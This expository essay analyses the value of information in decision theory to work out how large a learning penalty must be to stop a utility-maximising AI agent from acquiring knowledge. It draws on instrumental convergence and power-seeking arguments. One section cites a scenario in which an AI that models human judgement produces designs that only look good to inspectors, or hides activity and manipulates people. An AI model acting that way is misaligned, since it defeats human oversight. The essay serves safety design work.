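# How large a knowledge-acquisition penalty must be to outweigh the value of information

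## What is the value of information, and what would a penalty on learning do?

In decision theory, the value of information is the gain a decision-maker can expect from observing something before choosing rather than choosing straight away. A doctor who orders a test before operating hopes for such a gain, as does an oil company that surveys a field before drilling. Statisticians and economists worked out most of the theory in the 1950s and 1960s with people and firms in mind, who must spend money or time to get information.

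An artificial agent built to maximise some quantity has reason to learn whatever helps it do so, but its designers may not want it to. They could impose a *learning penalty*, an amount subtracted from the agent's utility when it acquires knowledge. Whether the penalty is large enough to deter learning depends on how much the knowledge is worth to the agent.

### Choosing with and without an observation

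An agent facing a decision is unsure which of several *states* of the world is the actual one. It gives each state a probability, and the probabilities it holds before observing anything are its *prior*. It has some acts to choose from. Each act leads, in each state, to an outcome with a *utility*, a number that measures how much the agent wants that outcome. The *expected utility* of an act a is the average of these numbers over the states s, weighted by their probabilities:

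EU(a) = Σ P(s) · u(a, s)

An expected-utility maximiser takes the act for which this sum is highest.

Now let the agent observe something first. The observation has several possible results e, each with a probability P(e). After seeing a result, the agent *conditionalises*: its new probability for each state is its old probability for that state given the result. Then it takes the act that now looks best. It cannot know in advance which result will come, but it can average over them. The value of information, V, is that average minus what the agent expects from choosing at once, before any cost:

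V = Σ P(e) · max EU(a | e) − max EU(a)

where "max" stands for the expected utility of the best available act.

An example from Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the formula. Horses A and B are equally likely to win tomorrow's race. A bet on either horse wins $1 if that horse wins and loses $2 otherwise, and the bettor may also stay out. Treat the dollars as utility. Either bet has an expected payoff of minus 50 cents, so without more information it is best to stay out and get nothing. An accurate weather forecast is available, and rain and sunshine are equally likely. Horse A has a three-in-four chance of winning in rain, and horse B has the same chance in sunshine. A bettor who has heard the forecast backs the favoured horse and expects ¾ × $1 − ¼ × $2, or 25 cents. This is the same for either forecast, so V is 25 cents.

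Someone who knew the winner for certain could do better still and collect the full dollar every time. That dollar is the *value of perfect information*, the value of an observation that reveals the true state:

Σ P(s) · max u(a, s) − max EU(a)

No observation of the state is worth more than perfect information. An agent that knows the state can pick the best act for it, while an agent with a partial clue must pick one act for all the states the clue leaves open. A penalty larger than the value of perfect information therefore deters every observation of the state.

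Decision analysts often prefer to state the value of information in money, as the highest price one should pay for it. This measure can rank information differently from the gain in expected utility. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, a paper in *Decision Analysis*, describes two departments in one organisation that have the same attitude to risk but different uncertainties to resolve. For risk tolerances between $2,200 and $4,850, one department gains more expected utility from its information, yet the other should be willing to pay more for its own. The two rankings are sure to match across different decisions only if utility is linear in money. Designers who subtract a penalty from utility need V in units of utility, because the agent will weigh V against the penalty.

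### Free information never hurts a maximiser

If information is free and an agent maximises expected utility, V cannot be negative, so the agent would not do better on average by not looking. The British statistician I. J. Good gave a short proof of this in 1967.

Let b be the act the agent would take without observing anything. Whatever result e it then observes, b is still available. So the best act after e is at least as good as b, judged by the agent's new probabilities:

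max EU(a | e) ≥ EU(b | e)

When we multiply both sides by P(e) and sum over all the results, the left side becomes the expected utility of choosing after the observation. The right side becomes the expected utility of b under the prior, because the agent's revised probabilities average out to its original ones. Hence V ≥ 0, which makes sense because an agent can always ignore what it has observed.

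V is exactly zero when the same act is best after every possible result. For example, a weather forecast, however informative, has no value to a bettor if the same bet is best whatever the forecast is.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* also presents the theorem as a picture. With two states, the expected utility of each act is a straight line when plotted against the probability of one of the states. The upper edge of these lines shows the expected utility of the best act at each probability, and it sags in the middle. An observation may raise or lower the agent's probability, but on average leaves it unchanged. Because the edge sags, its average height at the possible new probabilities is at least its height at the original one, and the difference is V. The philosopher Frank Ramsey drew much the same figure in the 1920s, in two unpublished manuscript pages on the value of knowledge. Torsell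 (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies another early version of the argument in a neglected 1931 paper.

Good assumes that observing does not change the state or the available acts (striking a match to find out whether it is dry breaks this condition), and that the choice of act has no bearing on which state is actual. He also assumes that the agent is certain it will conditionalise and then choose the best act. Neth shows that a maximiser that doubts this can be required to refuse free information. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise probabilities.

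If an agent meets these conditions, its goal never gives it a reason to decline free information. Designers who want it to abstain have to add a reason.

### Why charge an agent for learning?

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI start from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain intermediate goals serve almost any final goal. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, its best-known advocates, count staying alive and gaining resources among these goals. Gaining information is another candidate, because an agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to cure cancer can both usually do better by knowing more.

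*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) derives the claim about information formally. It considers an expected-utility maximiser with a randomly drawn utility function. The draw favours no outcome over any other, excludes no pattern of preferences in advance, and almost never yields an agent that is indifferent to everything. The agent must choose between two situations, each of which offers a set of *lotteries*, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about by some strategy. If one situation offers every lottery that the other does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the situation with the larger set.

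Information fits this scheme because an agent that has learned something can still act as though it hadn't, so every lottery it could have had by declining the information remains available. Free information therefore never shrinks the set of available lotteries and may enlarge it. Good's proof has the same central step. Tarsney concludes from this step that designers can expect an agent to lean towards information even if they don't know its final goals. He also points out that an agent may accept some loss or risk to reach the larger set. A learning penalty is one such loss, so the agent may accept it too.

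The result is an idealisation, as Tarsney acknowledges. Information is rarely free, and one path rarely offers every option that another does, since taking either usually closes off something available on the other. The theorem therefore supports a tendency but doesn't show how strong it would be in any particular machine.

None of this shows that learning is dangerous. That depends on what the agent might learn, and the most developed case for keeping an agent ignorant concerns knowledge of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. People inspect the design and find it good. If the AI has no model of human judgement, their approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If it has such a model, it may have found a design that merely looks good to the inspectors, so their inspection is no longer an independent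 check. Kumar and Garrabrant also expect programming errors to do more harm in a system that knows a great deal about people, because that knowledge makes it easier to hide activity or manipulate someone. They concede that it is hard to see how a system without that knowledge could be put to good use, and they don't regard their arguments as decisive.

Designers might try to get the same protection by building the agent ignorant, but it may still look things up later, and a learning penalty is meant to act on that choice. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers removed documents about dual-use biology, research that could also help someone make a weapon, from the training text. The resulting models lacked the knowledge and showed no observed loss in unrelated abilities. They also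 resisted attempts to train it back in, through as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, they could use the missing information when the researchers put it into the prompt, as a search tool might.

### The penalty as a price

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a utility function that adapts easily to this purpose. Their own aim was an AI that would filter spam or cure a cancer without changing the world in any important way besides. They wrote its utility as

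U = u − μR

where u is the ordinary utility function for the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ is a scaling factor that sets how heavily impact counts against the task. They wanted a bounded u, so that the AI would not accept a large R in exchange for a large gain in u.

For a learning penalty, the subtracted term has to measure learning instead of impact. Call that measure L, which frees the letter R for a reward in the example below:

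U = u − μL

The simplest L is 0 if the agent chooses at once and 1 if it makes an observation first. The penalty is then a fixed amount per observation, c, and the agent compares two numbers:

- choosing at once: max EU(a)
- observing first: Σ P(e) · max EU(a | e) − c

The lower line minus the upper line is V − c, so the agent learns exactly when V exceeds c and is indifferent when they are equal.

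The agent therefore weighs c against V when deciding whether to learn, but c doesn't change V itself. Nor does c affect how the agent uses knowledge it already has, because by then the penalty is the same whichever act it takes. People often face similar burdens when they seek information. Neth mentions library fees and the effort of processing information, and remarks that nobody thinks a buyer must read all the reviews before choosing a vacuum cleaner. A buyer who stops after three reviews has judged that the fourth isn't worth the trouble. Designers who set c add an artificial burden, and they have to set it in the same units as the task's utility, because whether a penalty of 10 is large or small depends on how much utility the task offers.

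Suppose an agent must deliver a package by route A or route B. Exactly one route is open, and the agent's prior probability that it is route A is 60%. The agent gets a reward of R for taking the open route and 0 for taking the blocked one. Before setting off, it can look at a camera feed that shows which route is open.

Without the camera, route A has an expected utility of 0.6R and route B has 0.4R. The agent takes route A and expects 0.6R. With the camera it always takes the open route and gets R. The camera reveals the true state, so its value is the value of perfect information:

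V = R − 0.6R = 0.4R

The 0.4 is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, and R is what the wrong guess would cost it.

Information from a less reliable source is worth less. Suppose that instead of a camera, the agent has a passer-by who names the open route correctly 80% of the time, whichever route that is. Following her advice earns 0.8R on average, so the advice is worth 0.2R. If she were right only 55% of the time, her advice would be worth nothing, because the agent would take route A whatever she said.

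Now set c at 10. The agent looks at the camera when 0.4R exceeds 10, which means when R exceeds 25. It asks the 80% passer-by, if she is the only source, when R exceeds 50. For the camera, the numbers run as follows:

| Reward R | Choosing at once (0.6R) | Looking first (R − 10) | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | takes route A without looking |
| 20 | 12 | 10 | takes route A without looking |
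| 25 | 15 | 15 | is indifferent |
| 30 | 18 | 20 | looks |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | looks |

The *stakes* of a decision are the differences in utility between its outcomes, here the difference between R and 0. The *break-even stake*, at which V equals the penalty, is 25. If the reward rises from 20 to 30, the agent's prior and the camera stay the same, but V rises from 8 to 12 because a wrong turn forfeits more reward. V then exceeds 10, so the penalty no longer keeps the agent from looking.

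## How does the value of information grow with the stakes?

In the delivery example V was 0.4R, so doubling the reward doubled the value of the camera. In every decision problem, if all the utilities grow by the same factor, the value of information grows by that factor too.

### Multiplying every utility by the same number

Take any decision problem and replace the utility u with ku + b, where k is a positive number and b is any number at all. An expected utility is an average, so the expected utility of each act changes in the same way, from EU(a) to k · EU(a) + b. The ranking of the acts stays as it was. Whatever act was best before the observation is still best, and so is whatever act was best after each result. With the new utilities the formula for V becomes

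new V = Σ P(e) · [k · max EU(a | e) + b] − [k · max EU(a) + b]

The probabilities P(e) sum to 1, so averaging leaves the first b unchanged and it cancels the second. What remains is k times the old V:

new V = kV

Multiplying every utility by k therefore multiplies V by k. Adding an amount to every utility leaves V unchanged, even if the amount varies with the state, as long as it is the same for every act. So V depends on the stakes, not on how well off the agent is. For example, an agent that receives a million whenever it rains, whatever it does, has no more reason to consult a forecast than before.

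For a fixed penalty the consequence is simple. The agent learns when kV exceeds c, and if V is above zero some k is large enough. Here is the delivery agent again, with c at 10:

| Reward R | V of the camera (0.4R) | V − c | Does the agent look? | Accuracy at which a passer-by is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | −6 | no | none is high enough |
| 25 | 10 | 0 | indifferent | 100% |
| 100 | 40 | 30 | yes | 70% |
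| 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,990 | yes | 60.1% |

The last column concerns an agent that has no camera and can only ask a passer-by. The agent's own guess is right 60% of the time, so if the passer-by is right with probability q above 0.6, her advice is worth (q − 0.6)R. As the reward R rises, the agent will accept the penalty for consulting less reliable sources. At a reward of 100, the passer-by must be right 70% of the time before the agent will ask her. At 10,000, she only has to be slightly more reliable than the agent's own guess.

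The proof also shows why "a penalty of 10" is meaningful only once the designers have fixed the scale of u. The functions u and 100u rank every gamble the same way, so they describe the same preferences about the task. Suppose engineers rewrite an agent's rewards in cents instead of dollars and leave the penalty at 10. The agent does the task as before, but the penalty is now a hundredth as large relative to the rewards.

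Economists faced the same difficulty when they weighed the benefits of information against its price. In *Economics of Information Systems*, Marschak (1969) writes an information user's utility as the benefit minus the cost, with the cost multiplied by a factor that converts it to the same units as the benefit. He calls this subtraction a convenient but rather special assumption. A designer who adds a learning penalty to a utility function makes this assumption true by construction.

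The camera reveals the same fact at every R, and a measure of information based only on probabilities gives the same amount each time. Marschak quotes the decision analyst Ronald Howard, who objected to such measures in 1966. Under them, losing everything in the stock market and having whale steak for dinner carry the same amount of information if they are equally probable. Howard concluded that no theory based only on probabilities could describe how much uncertainty matters to a decision maker. A penalty that depends only on how much the agent learns also ignores the stakes, so it stays constant while V rises.

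### When larger stakes add nothing

The scaling proof multiplies every utility by the same factor. In practice, stakes often grow in only one direction. If the worst outcome gets worse while the best one stays the same, V may not grow at all.

Suppose the agent can play safe and get 0, or take a risk that gains G with probability p and otherwise loses L. The risk has an expected utility of pG − (1−p)L, and without further information the agent takes it if this is above zero. An agent with perfect information takes the risk only when it will pay off, and so expects pG. The value of perfect information is the difference:

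V = pG − max(0, pG − (1−p)L)

If the agent would otherwise have played safe, the second term is 0 and V is pG, the gains it would have passed up. If it would otherwise have taken the risk, V comes to (1−p)L, the losses that the information spares it. The agent plays safe when pG is the smaller of these amounts and takes the risk when (1−p)L is, so in both cases

V = min(pG, (1−p)L)

Suppose an agent runs a factory line that an alarm has stopped. Nine in ten alarms are false. Restarting the line gains 100 if the alarm is false, but if the alarm is real, restarting wrecks a machine, at a loss of L. An inspection would reveal whether the alarm is real.

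| Possible loss L | Choice without inspecting | V of the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | restarts | 10 |
| 500 | restarts | 50 |
| 900 | indifferent | 90 |
| 9,000 | leaves the line off | 90 |
| 1,000,000 | leaves the line off | 90 |

V rises with the loss L until L reaches 900 and then stays constant, because beyond that point the agent would leave the line off if it didn't inspect. A penalty of 100 therefore deters inspection even when a million is at risk. Similarly, with L fixed at 500, V never exceeds 50 however large the gain from restarting, because a large enough gain makes the agent restart without inspecting.

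This ceiling exists only because the agent has a safe option whose value does not change. Suppose instead that the agent has no safe option and must cut one of two wires. It is 60% sure which wire is right, and it loses L if it cuts the wrong one. V is then 0.4L, which keeps growing with L. A penalty that is large enough for an agent with a safe option may therefore be far too small for one that has to act.

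Large stakes also add nothing when no result of the observation could change the choice, because k times zero is zero. Weak evidence often cannot change the choice, as with the advice of the passer-by who is right 55% of the time. A 1984 theorem by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gives a general version of this: under certain conditions, a very small amount of information has no value at the margin. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) extends the theorem to a wider class of decisions. The main conditions are that the observation improves smoothly from pure noise and that the agent's best choice also changes smoothly, starting from a single act it would take whatever it observed. If such information is ever to be useful, its value must grow faster than its quantity over some range.

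The passer-by's advice fits this pattern. As her accuracy rises from 50%, it is worth nothing until she passes 60%, and then each further point is worth R/100. Chade and Schlee also explain that the pattern breaks down when two acts tie for best under the prior, because even a slight clue can then change the choice and so have value. If the agent had thought the two routes equally likely, advice that was right 51% of the time would have been worth 0.01R. An undecided agent is therefore much harder to deter from seeking weak evidence than one that already leans firmly towards an act.

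### Knowledge that the agent can use again

So far the agent has made only one decision, but it keeps what it learns, and the same fact may bear on many later decisions. If the fact bears on n decisions with the same stakes, and the agent would not otherwise find it out, the information is worth nV.

Where the decisions go on indefinitely, the agent may give each one less weight than the one before. Let γ be the *discount factor*, the weight of each decision relative to its predecessor. The knowledge is then worth

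V + γV + γ²V + … = V/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 this is 100V. The agent pays a one-off charge only once, so the charge has to outweigh the whole stream.

When a single delivery earns a reward of 10, looking at the camera is worth 4 to the delivery agent, so a penalty of 10 deters it from looking. If the agent has three packages to deliver and the same route stays open throughout, looking is worth 12 and the agent looks. With an endless series of deliveries and a discount factor γ of 0.99, looking is worth 400. The break-even reward per delivery falls from 25 for a single delivery to 0.25 for the endless series. To restore it to 25, the designers would have to raise the penalty from 10 to 1,000.

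These figures assume that the agent learns nothing from making the deliveries, which is often unrealistic. If it sends the first package by route A, it finds out whether the road is blocked and so knows which route to use from then on. The camera would then be worth only the 0.4R it saves on the first trip.

An agent may even choose an action because of what it will learn from it. Chade and Schlee describe a firm that is unsure how strongly demand for its product responds to price. Sales at one particular price teach it nothing about this, and it learns more the further it moves from that price. The firm may therefore give up some profit today to set a price that will teach it something useful for later. A learning penalty that applied only to cameras and search engines would not deter this kind of learning. To deter it, designers would have to penalize the agent for what it learns from its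 own actions, and most actions teach it something.

The endless stream's value of 100V also depends on the fact staying true. Suppose that before each new delivery there is a one-in-ten chance that the roadworks move, making the agent's knowledge worthless. Each delivery then counts for 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891, times as much as the one before, and the stream is worth only about 9.2V. The required penalty can therefore depend more on how quickly the world changes than on how patient the agent is.

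In a changing world, an agent may want to keep observing, but further observations may eventually have no value. Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, work out when this happens for a simple kind of search. For example, a naval unit might be tracking a submarine that moves each day between m sectors. The probability of each move depends only on where the submarine is now, which makes its path a *Markov chain*. Each day the unit searches one sector and learns only whether the submarine was there. Only the final day's search counts towards the unit's utility, and the earlier searches inform that final choice.

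Suppose first that the chain is *stationary*, meaning that before any search the odds for each sector are the same on every day. Starting the search earlier then never lowers the unit's expected utility. The benefit of doing so also shrinks quickly. If utility runs from 0 to 1, then after j observations the most that any number of further ones could add is

(1 − 1/m)^j

With four sectors and ten observations this is about 0.06. Shaiderman and Solan also prove that once an extra observation adds nothing, no later one does either. In one of their examples with four states, the best guess from the prior alone is right 40% of the time. One observation raises this to 48.9% and a second to 50.0%, after which further observations add nothing. For some other chains, the value keeps rising slowly forever. If each day's state is drawn independently of the past, even the first observation is worthless.

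Suppose there are four sectors, each observation carries a penalty of 10, and the unit decides in advance how many to make. The bound then implies that if finding the submarine is worth 100, the value of a tenth observation cannot outweigh its penalty. If finding it is worth 10,000, the value of a twenty-sixth cannot. So when the stakes rise a hundredfold, the largest number of observations the unit could want rises only from nine to 25. The penalty that would stop it from making the first one still rises a hundredfold.

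When the chain is not stationary, a longer search can leave the unit worse off. In a two-state example, the chance of a correct final guess falls from two-thirds towards 60% as the final day moves later. The loss comes from the delay, although Shaiderman and Solan describe it as a negative value of information. Whatever the unit has observed, the first state is at least as good a guess as the second, so the observations never change the choice. Their value is therefore exactly zero by the definition of V used here, which is consistent with Good's theorem.

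### When the agent sets its own stakes

A designer who compares c with V usually has in mind a task with a reward of a particular size. Some agents can choose that size, such as a firm deciding how much to produce or an investor deciding how much to invest. They have to choose it together with how much to learn.

*Informational Economies of Scale* (Wilson, 1975) examines this connection in several examples of firms that can buy technological information. Physical production in these examples has no economies of scale, so doubling all inputs only doubles output. But the opportunity to buy information may create economies of scale, because better information justifies operating on a larger scale, which in turn justifies buying better information. When the firm adjusts both, its optimal scale has no limit.

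The delivery agent can face the same situation if it may send as many packages as it likes and the same route is open for all of them. Each package costs 7 to send, whether or not it arrives, and earns 10 if it does, so delivery has no economies of scale. The penalty for looking at the camera is still 10, and the agent incurs it only once.

Without the camera, the agent expects to lose 1 on each package it sends by route A (0.6 × 10 − 7) and more on route B, so it sends nothing. With the camera every package arrives and brings a profit of 3. If the agent looks first and sends N packages, it ends up with

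3N − 10

For three packages this is −1, so the agent would do better to stay idle. For four it is 2, for a hundred it is 290, and it keeps rising with N. Information makes the deliveries worthwhile, and with enough deliveries their total value exceeds the penalty. The penalty therefore deters the agent only from plans with three or fewer packages. If the agent can send 1,000 packages, the penalty must exceed 3,000 to deter it, even if its designers expected it to send two.

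The example depends on the cost and reward per package staying the same however many packages the agent sends. If customers paid less for each additional package, or if drivers became scarce, the best N would be finite and so would the penalty needed. The example also gives the agent only one fact to learn. Where an agent can buy more or less accurate information, the amount it buys may also grow with the scale.

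In *The Demand for Information and the Distribution of Income*, Arrow (1986) considered investors who learn about rates of return. The value of knowing a rate depends on how much money one will invest at that rate, while the cost of finding it out does not. In *The economics of information*, Arrow (1996) drew the same link between the value of new technical information and a firm's scale of operation.

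The investor in the 1986 model has wealth A and divides it among bets on the value of an unknown quantity. Arrow assumes that the investor's utility is a power function of final wealth, so rich and poor investors have the same attitudes to proportional gains and losses. The unknown quantity follows a bell curve with *precision* h, which is one divided by the variance, so a narrower curve has a higher precision. Before betting, the investor can buy a signal that raises the precision from h to H. Each unit of added precision costs the same amount, which Arrow also writes as c, much as each extra interview in an opinion poll costs the same.

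What the investor ends up with is proportional to the money left for betting, multiplied by the square root of the precision:

[A − c(H − h)] · √H

Buying more precision raises the second factor and lowers the first. The product is highest when

H = (A/c + h)/3

so a richer investor buys more precision. The following figures come from setting both the price c and the initial precision h to 1. The result is the sure sum that the investor would find as good as the bets, in units that make it equal to A for an investor who buys no signal.

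| Wealth A | Precision bought | Money left to bet | Result | Result per unit of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 1.5 |
| 26 | 8 | 18 | 54 | 2.1 |
| 299 | 99 | 200 | 2,000 | 6.7 |

An investor with wealth of 2hc or less buys no information, so 2hc corresponds to the break-even stake. This threshold doubles if the price of precision doubles. Above the threshold, the share of wealth spent on information rises towards a third as wealth grows. In this model, making an agent more risk-averse would not change how much precision it buys.

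These numbers imply that someone with a hundred times as much to invest earns about ten times the rate of return. Arrow called this not credible, and the data he had on American investors did not support it. He suggested that information may cost the wealthy more, because they could earn more by using their time in other ways, and that research can remove only part of the uncertainty about an investment. Such a limit would stop the rate of return from rising with wealth, but V would still grow, because even a fixed improvement in the rate is worth more on a larger sum.

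## How large must a fixed penalty be?

A fixed penalty c deters the delivery agent from looking at the camera when c exceeds V. Designers can calculate V exactly only if they know the agent's prior, its utilities and everything it might observe. If they know less, they can look for an upper bound on V. Any penalty above that bound is large enough, but the less they know, the larger the penalty has to be.

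### Two bounds that cover every observation

The crudest bound on V is the *utility range*, the best possible utility in a task minus the worst. The agent can expect at most the best utility after an observation and at least the worst without one, so V, the difference between the two expectations, cannot exceed the range. With a reward R of 25, the delivery agent's utility range is 25, so a penalty of 25 deters it from every observation, whatever its prior.

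Designers who also know the prior and the utility of each act in each state can instead use the value of perfect information, which for this agent is 0.4R, or 10. A penalty equal to the range is 2.5 times as large as this agent requires.

However, no smaller fraction of the range would be enough for every task. Suppose there are n equally likely routes and only one is open. A guess is right with probability 1/n, and an agent with a camera is always right, so

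V = R(1 − 1/n)

At a reward of 25, the camera is worth 12.50 with two routes, 22.50 with ten and about 24.98 with a thousand. A penalty of 24.90 would be too small if there were more than 250 routes. Delivery agents rarely face so many, but a safe with a four-digit code has 10,000 combinations. Learning the code would be worth 99.99% of the reward to an agent with one attempt at opening it.

### A tighter bound for weak clues

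The value of perfect information is the same bound for a rumour as for a camera. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves one that shrinks as the observation gets less informative. This July preprint is about search algorithms, which must decide which computations are worth running before they return an answer. Translated from losses into utilities, the result is

V ≤ range × √(I/2)

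Here I is the *mutual information* between the observation and the state, which is how much the observation reduces uncertainty about the state on average. It is measured in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

The proof begins with how far an observation moves the agent's probabilities. The *total variation distance* between two sets of probabilities p and q is the total amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other:

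TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|

If the camera shows that route A is open, the agent's probabilities go from 60% and 40% to 100% and 0%, a distance of 0.4. Moving probability from one state to another changes an act's expected utility by at most the range for each unit moved. So the expected utility of every act changes by at most range × TV, and the expected utility of the best act can't change by more than that either. Write p for the prior and p_e for the agent's probabilities after result e. Averaging over the results gives

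V ≤ range × Σ P(e) · TV(p, p_e)

The next step brings in another measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D_e = Σ p_e(s) · ln(p_e(s)/p(s))

*Pinsker's inequality*, a standard result in information theory, states that TV(p, p_e) is never more than √(D_e/2). Substituting this gives

V ≤ range × Σ P(e) · √(D_e/2)

The last step uses *Jensen's inequality*. The square-root curve gets flatter as it rises, so the average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average. We can therefore move the average inside the root. The average of D_e over all the results equals the mutual information I, which completes the proof.

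For the camera, D_e is 0.511 if route A is open and 0.916 if route B is. Their average, weighted by 60% and 40%, is 0.673 nats. At a reward of 25, the bound is 25 × √(0.673/2), or about 14.5, while the true V is 10. Slightly more than half of the gap comes from Pinsker's inequality. The bound is 12.0 after the total variation step, Pinsker's inequality raises it to about 14.4, and Jensen's inequality adds about 0.1.

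So the value of perfect information is the tighter bound for the camera. In this example, the information bound is tighter when an observation carries less than 0.32 nats. An observation that carries 0.02 nats, for instance, can be worth at most 2.5.

| What the agent consults | Information (nats) | Bound at R = 25 | True V |
|---|---|---|---|
| camera | 0.673 | 14.5 | 10 |
| passer-by who is right 80% of the time | 0.186 | 7.6 | 5 |
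| passer-by who is right 60% of the time | 0.019 | 2.5 | 0 |

The bound is well above the value of the information in the last row. If the agent had thought the two routes equally likely, though, the same passer-by would have provided 0.020 nats of information, worth 2.5, which is almost exactly the bound. Designers who know only the range and the amount of information, I, have to allow for this case.

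If they also know the prior, they can do better. The Soviet mathematician Ruslan Stratonovich defined the highest value that any observation can have if it carries no more than a given amount of information. *A Generalization of the Stratonovich's Value of Information* (2022) extends this ceiling to other measures of information and proves that some observation attains it. For the delivery agent, the ceiling for 0.02 nats is about 1.0. The clue that attains it indicates route A about 86% of the time and leaves the agent 64% sure of whichever route it indicates. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information*, treat this kind of ceiling as the counterpart of an older engineering problem: how much information a signal must carry to keep errors below a set level.

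The information bound is no help above 2 nats, where it exceeds the range, and perfect information about eight or more equally likely routes already carries more than that. Tuisov points out that the information term, I, must cover everything about the state that affects the agent's losses. If the agent earned more for faster deliveries, for instance, counting only information about which route is faster would not be enough, because the size of the difference would matter too. The bound also gives only a maximum, since an observation can carry a lot of information and be worth nothing.

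If the designers know how many states there are, the total variation step also gives a tighter bound than the utility range. When the state is s, perfect information shifts a probability of 1 − p(s). With n states, this shift averages at most 1 − 1/n, so no observation is worth more than the utility range times 1 − 1/n. For the n equally likely routes, the value of perfect information equals this bound. With two routes and a reward of 25, a penalty of 12.5 is therefore enough for any prior.

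### Facts that are worthless on their own

An agent may make several observations before it chooses. If designers calculate V for each observation separately, they can set the penalty far too low.

Suppose a parcel travels along a sorting line towards bay 1 and passes two junctions. Each junction independently has a 50% chance of switching the parcel to the other belt. The parcel arrives at bay 2 if exactly one junction switches it, and at bay 1 otherwise. The agent must send a van to one of the bays and earns 100 if the parcel is there.

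Inspecting one junction has no value, because the parcel is still equally likely to arrive at either bay. Inspecting both reveals where it will arrive, which is worth 50. With a penalty of 10 per inspection, an agent loses 10 if it inspects one junction and then chooses, but gains 30 if it inspects both (50 minus 20 in penalties). To deter the agent from inspecting both, the designers need a penalty above 25 per inspection, even though each inspection on its own has a V of zero.

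Two observations are *complements* if each is worth more to someone who already has the other, and *substitutes* if each is worth less. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, illustrate both with a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are probably substitutes. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because neither predicts rain very well alone, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

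It isn't clear how often strong complements occur in practice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) shows that strong complements are possible, using the same structure as the two junctions. However, it reports no explicit observations of them in the tasks it surveys, in which people and AI systems made decisions together.

A milder version needs no special structure, only several pieces of weak evidence. Advice from one passer-by who is right 55% of the time is worth nothing to the delivery agent. Advice from two is also worth nothing, because route A remains very slightly more likely even if both name route B. But if three independently name route B, the agent should switch, which makes asking three worth about 0.012R.

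The agent can also stop as soon as one of them names route A, so it would ask 1.73 people on average. With a penalty of 10 per question, the expected benefit of this plan outweighs its expected penalty once R exceeds about 1,460. An agent that considered one question at a time would never ask the first, however large the reward.

In *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, Frazier and Powell consider how to find the best of many options with a limited number of measurements. When the options look identical at the start, it is often better to ignore some of them completely and measure the rest more thoroughly, because a little evidence about every option may not change the choice.

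The proof of the information bound has the same problem. Tuisov distinguishes the *myopic* value of a computation, which is its value if the algorithm stops right afterwards, from its *dynamic* value, which includes whatever it makes possible later. The theorem bounds the myopic value. Each junction on the sorting line alone carries zero nats about the parcel's destination, so the bound is zero when applied to one inspection at a time. The two inspections together carry 0.69 nats, and treating them as a single observation gives a bound of 59, which is above the true value of 50.

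Designers therefore have to compare the value of the agent's whole plan of inquiry with the total penalty it would incur. Checking every plan soon becomes impractical, since 30 possible observations form more than a billion combinations. Chen and Waggoner prove that there is no general shortcut. If the observations are substitutes, an efficient algorithm can find a set worth at least 63% as much as the best one of the permitted size. If they are complements, no algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the best value without evaluating exponentially many combinations. An agent may struggle to find the valuable combinations for the same reason, but relying on that would be risky.

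We can use the value of perfect information to set a large enough penalty without searching through every observation plan. No plan can be worth more than learning the state, and every plan includes at least one observation. If the penalty for each observation exceeds the value of perfect information, counting every decision the knowledge could inform, the agent won't start any plan.

### When designers don't know the stakes

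So far the designers have known the reward before setting the penalty. If they deploy an agent for many tasks, they will probably have to choose one penalty without knowing how large the stakes will be.

Suppose every task resembles the delivery with the camera, the smallest reward is 1, and the share of tasks with a reward above R is 1/R. So one task in ten has a reward above 10, and one in a thousand above 1,000. The agent knows each task's reward when it starts. It looks when 0.4R exceeds c, so the share of tasks in which it looks is 0.4/c. A penalty ten times as large cuts that share to a tenth of its size, but no penalty reduces it to zero.

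The tasks in which the penalty fails are also the ones with the most at stake. Among a million tasks, about one should have a reward above a million. If we treat a million as the largest reward, the figures are roughly as follows:

| Penalty c | Tasks in which the agent looks, per million | Their share of all rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40,000 | 77% |
| 100 | 4,000 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 43% |
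| 10,000 | 40 | 27% |

A fixed penalty of 1,000 is large enough in 99.96% of tasks, but the remaining 0.04% account for more than two-fifths of the total reward.

The 1/R rule is a *power law*, in which the share of cases above a given size falls as a fixed power of that size. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* estimates the powers for a dozen quantities. For the fortunes of the richest Americans in 2003, the share falls as 1/R^1.09, slightly faster than 1/R. For the intensity of wars between 1816 and 1980, measured by deaths relative to population, it falls more slowly, as 1/R^0.80. If an agent's stakes were distributed like those wars, a tenfold penalty would cut the failures only about sixfold.

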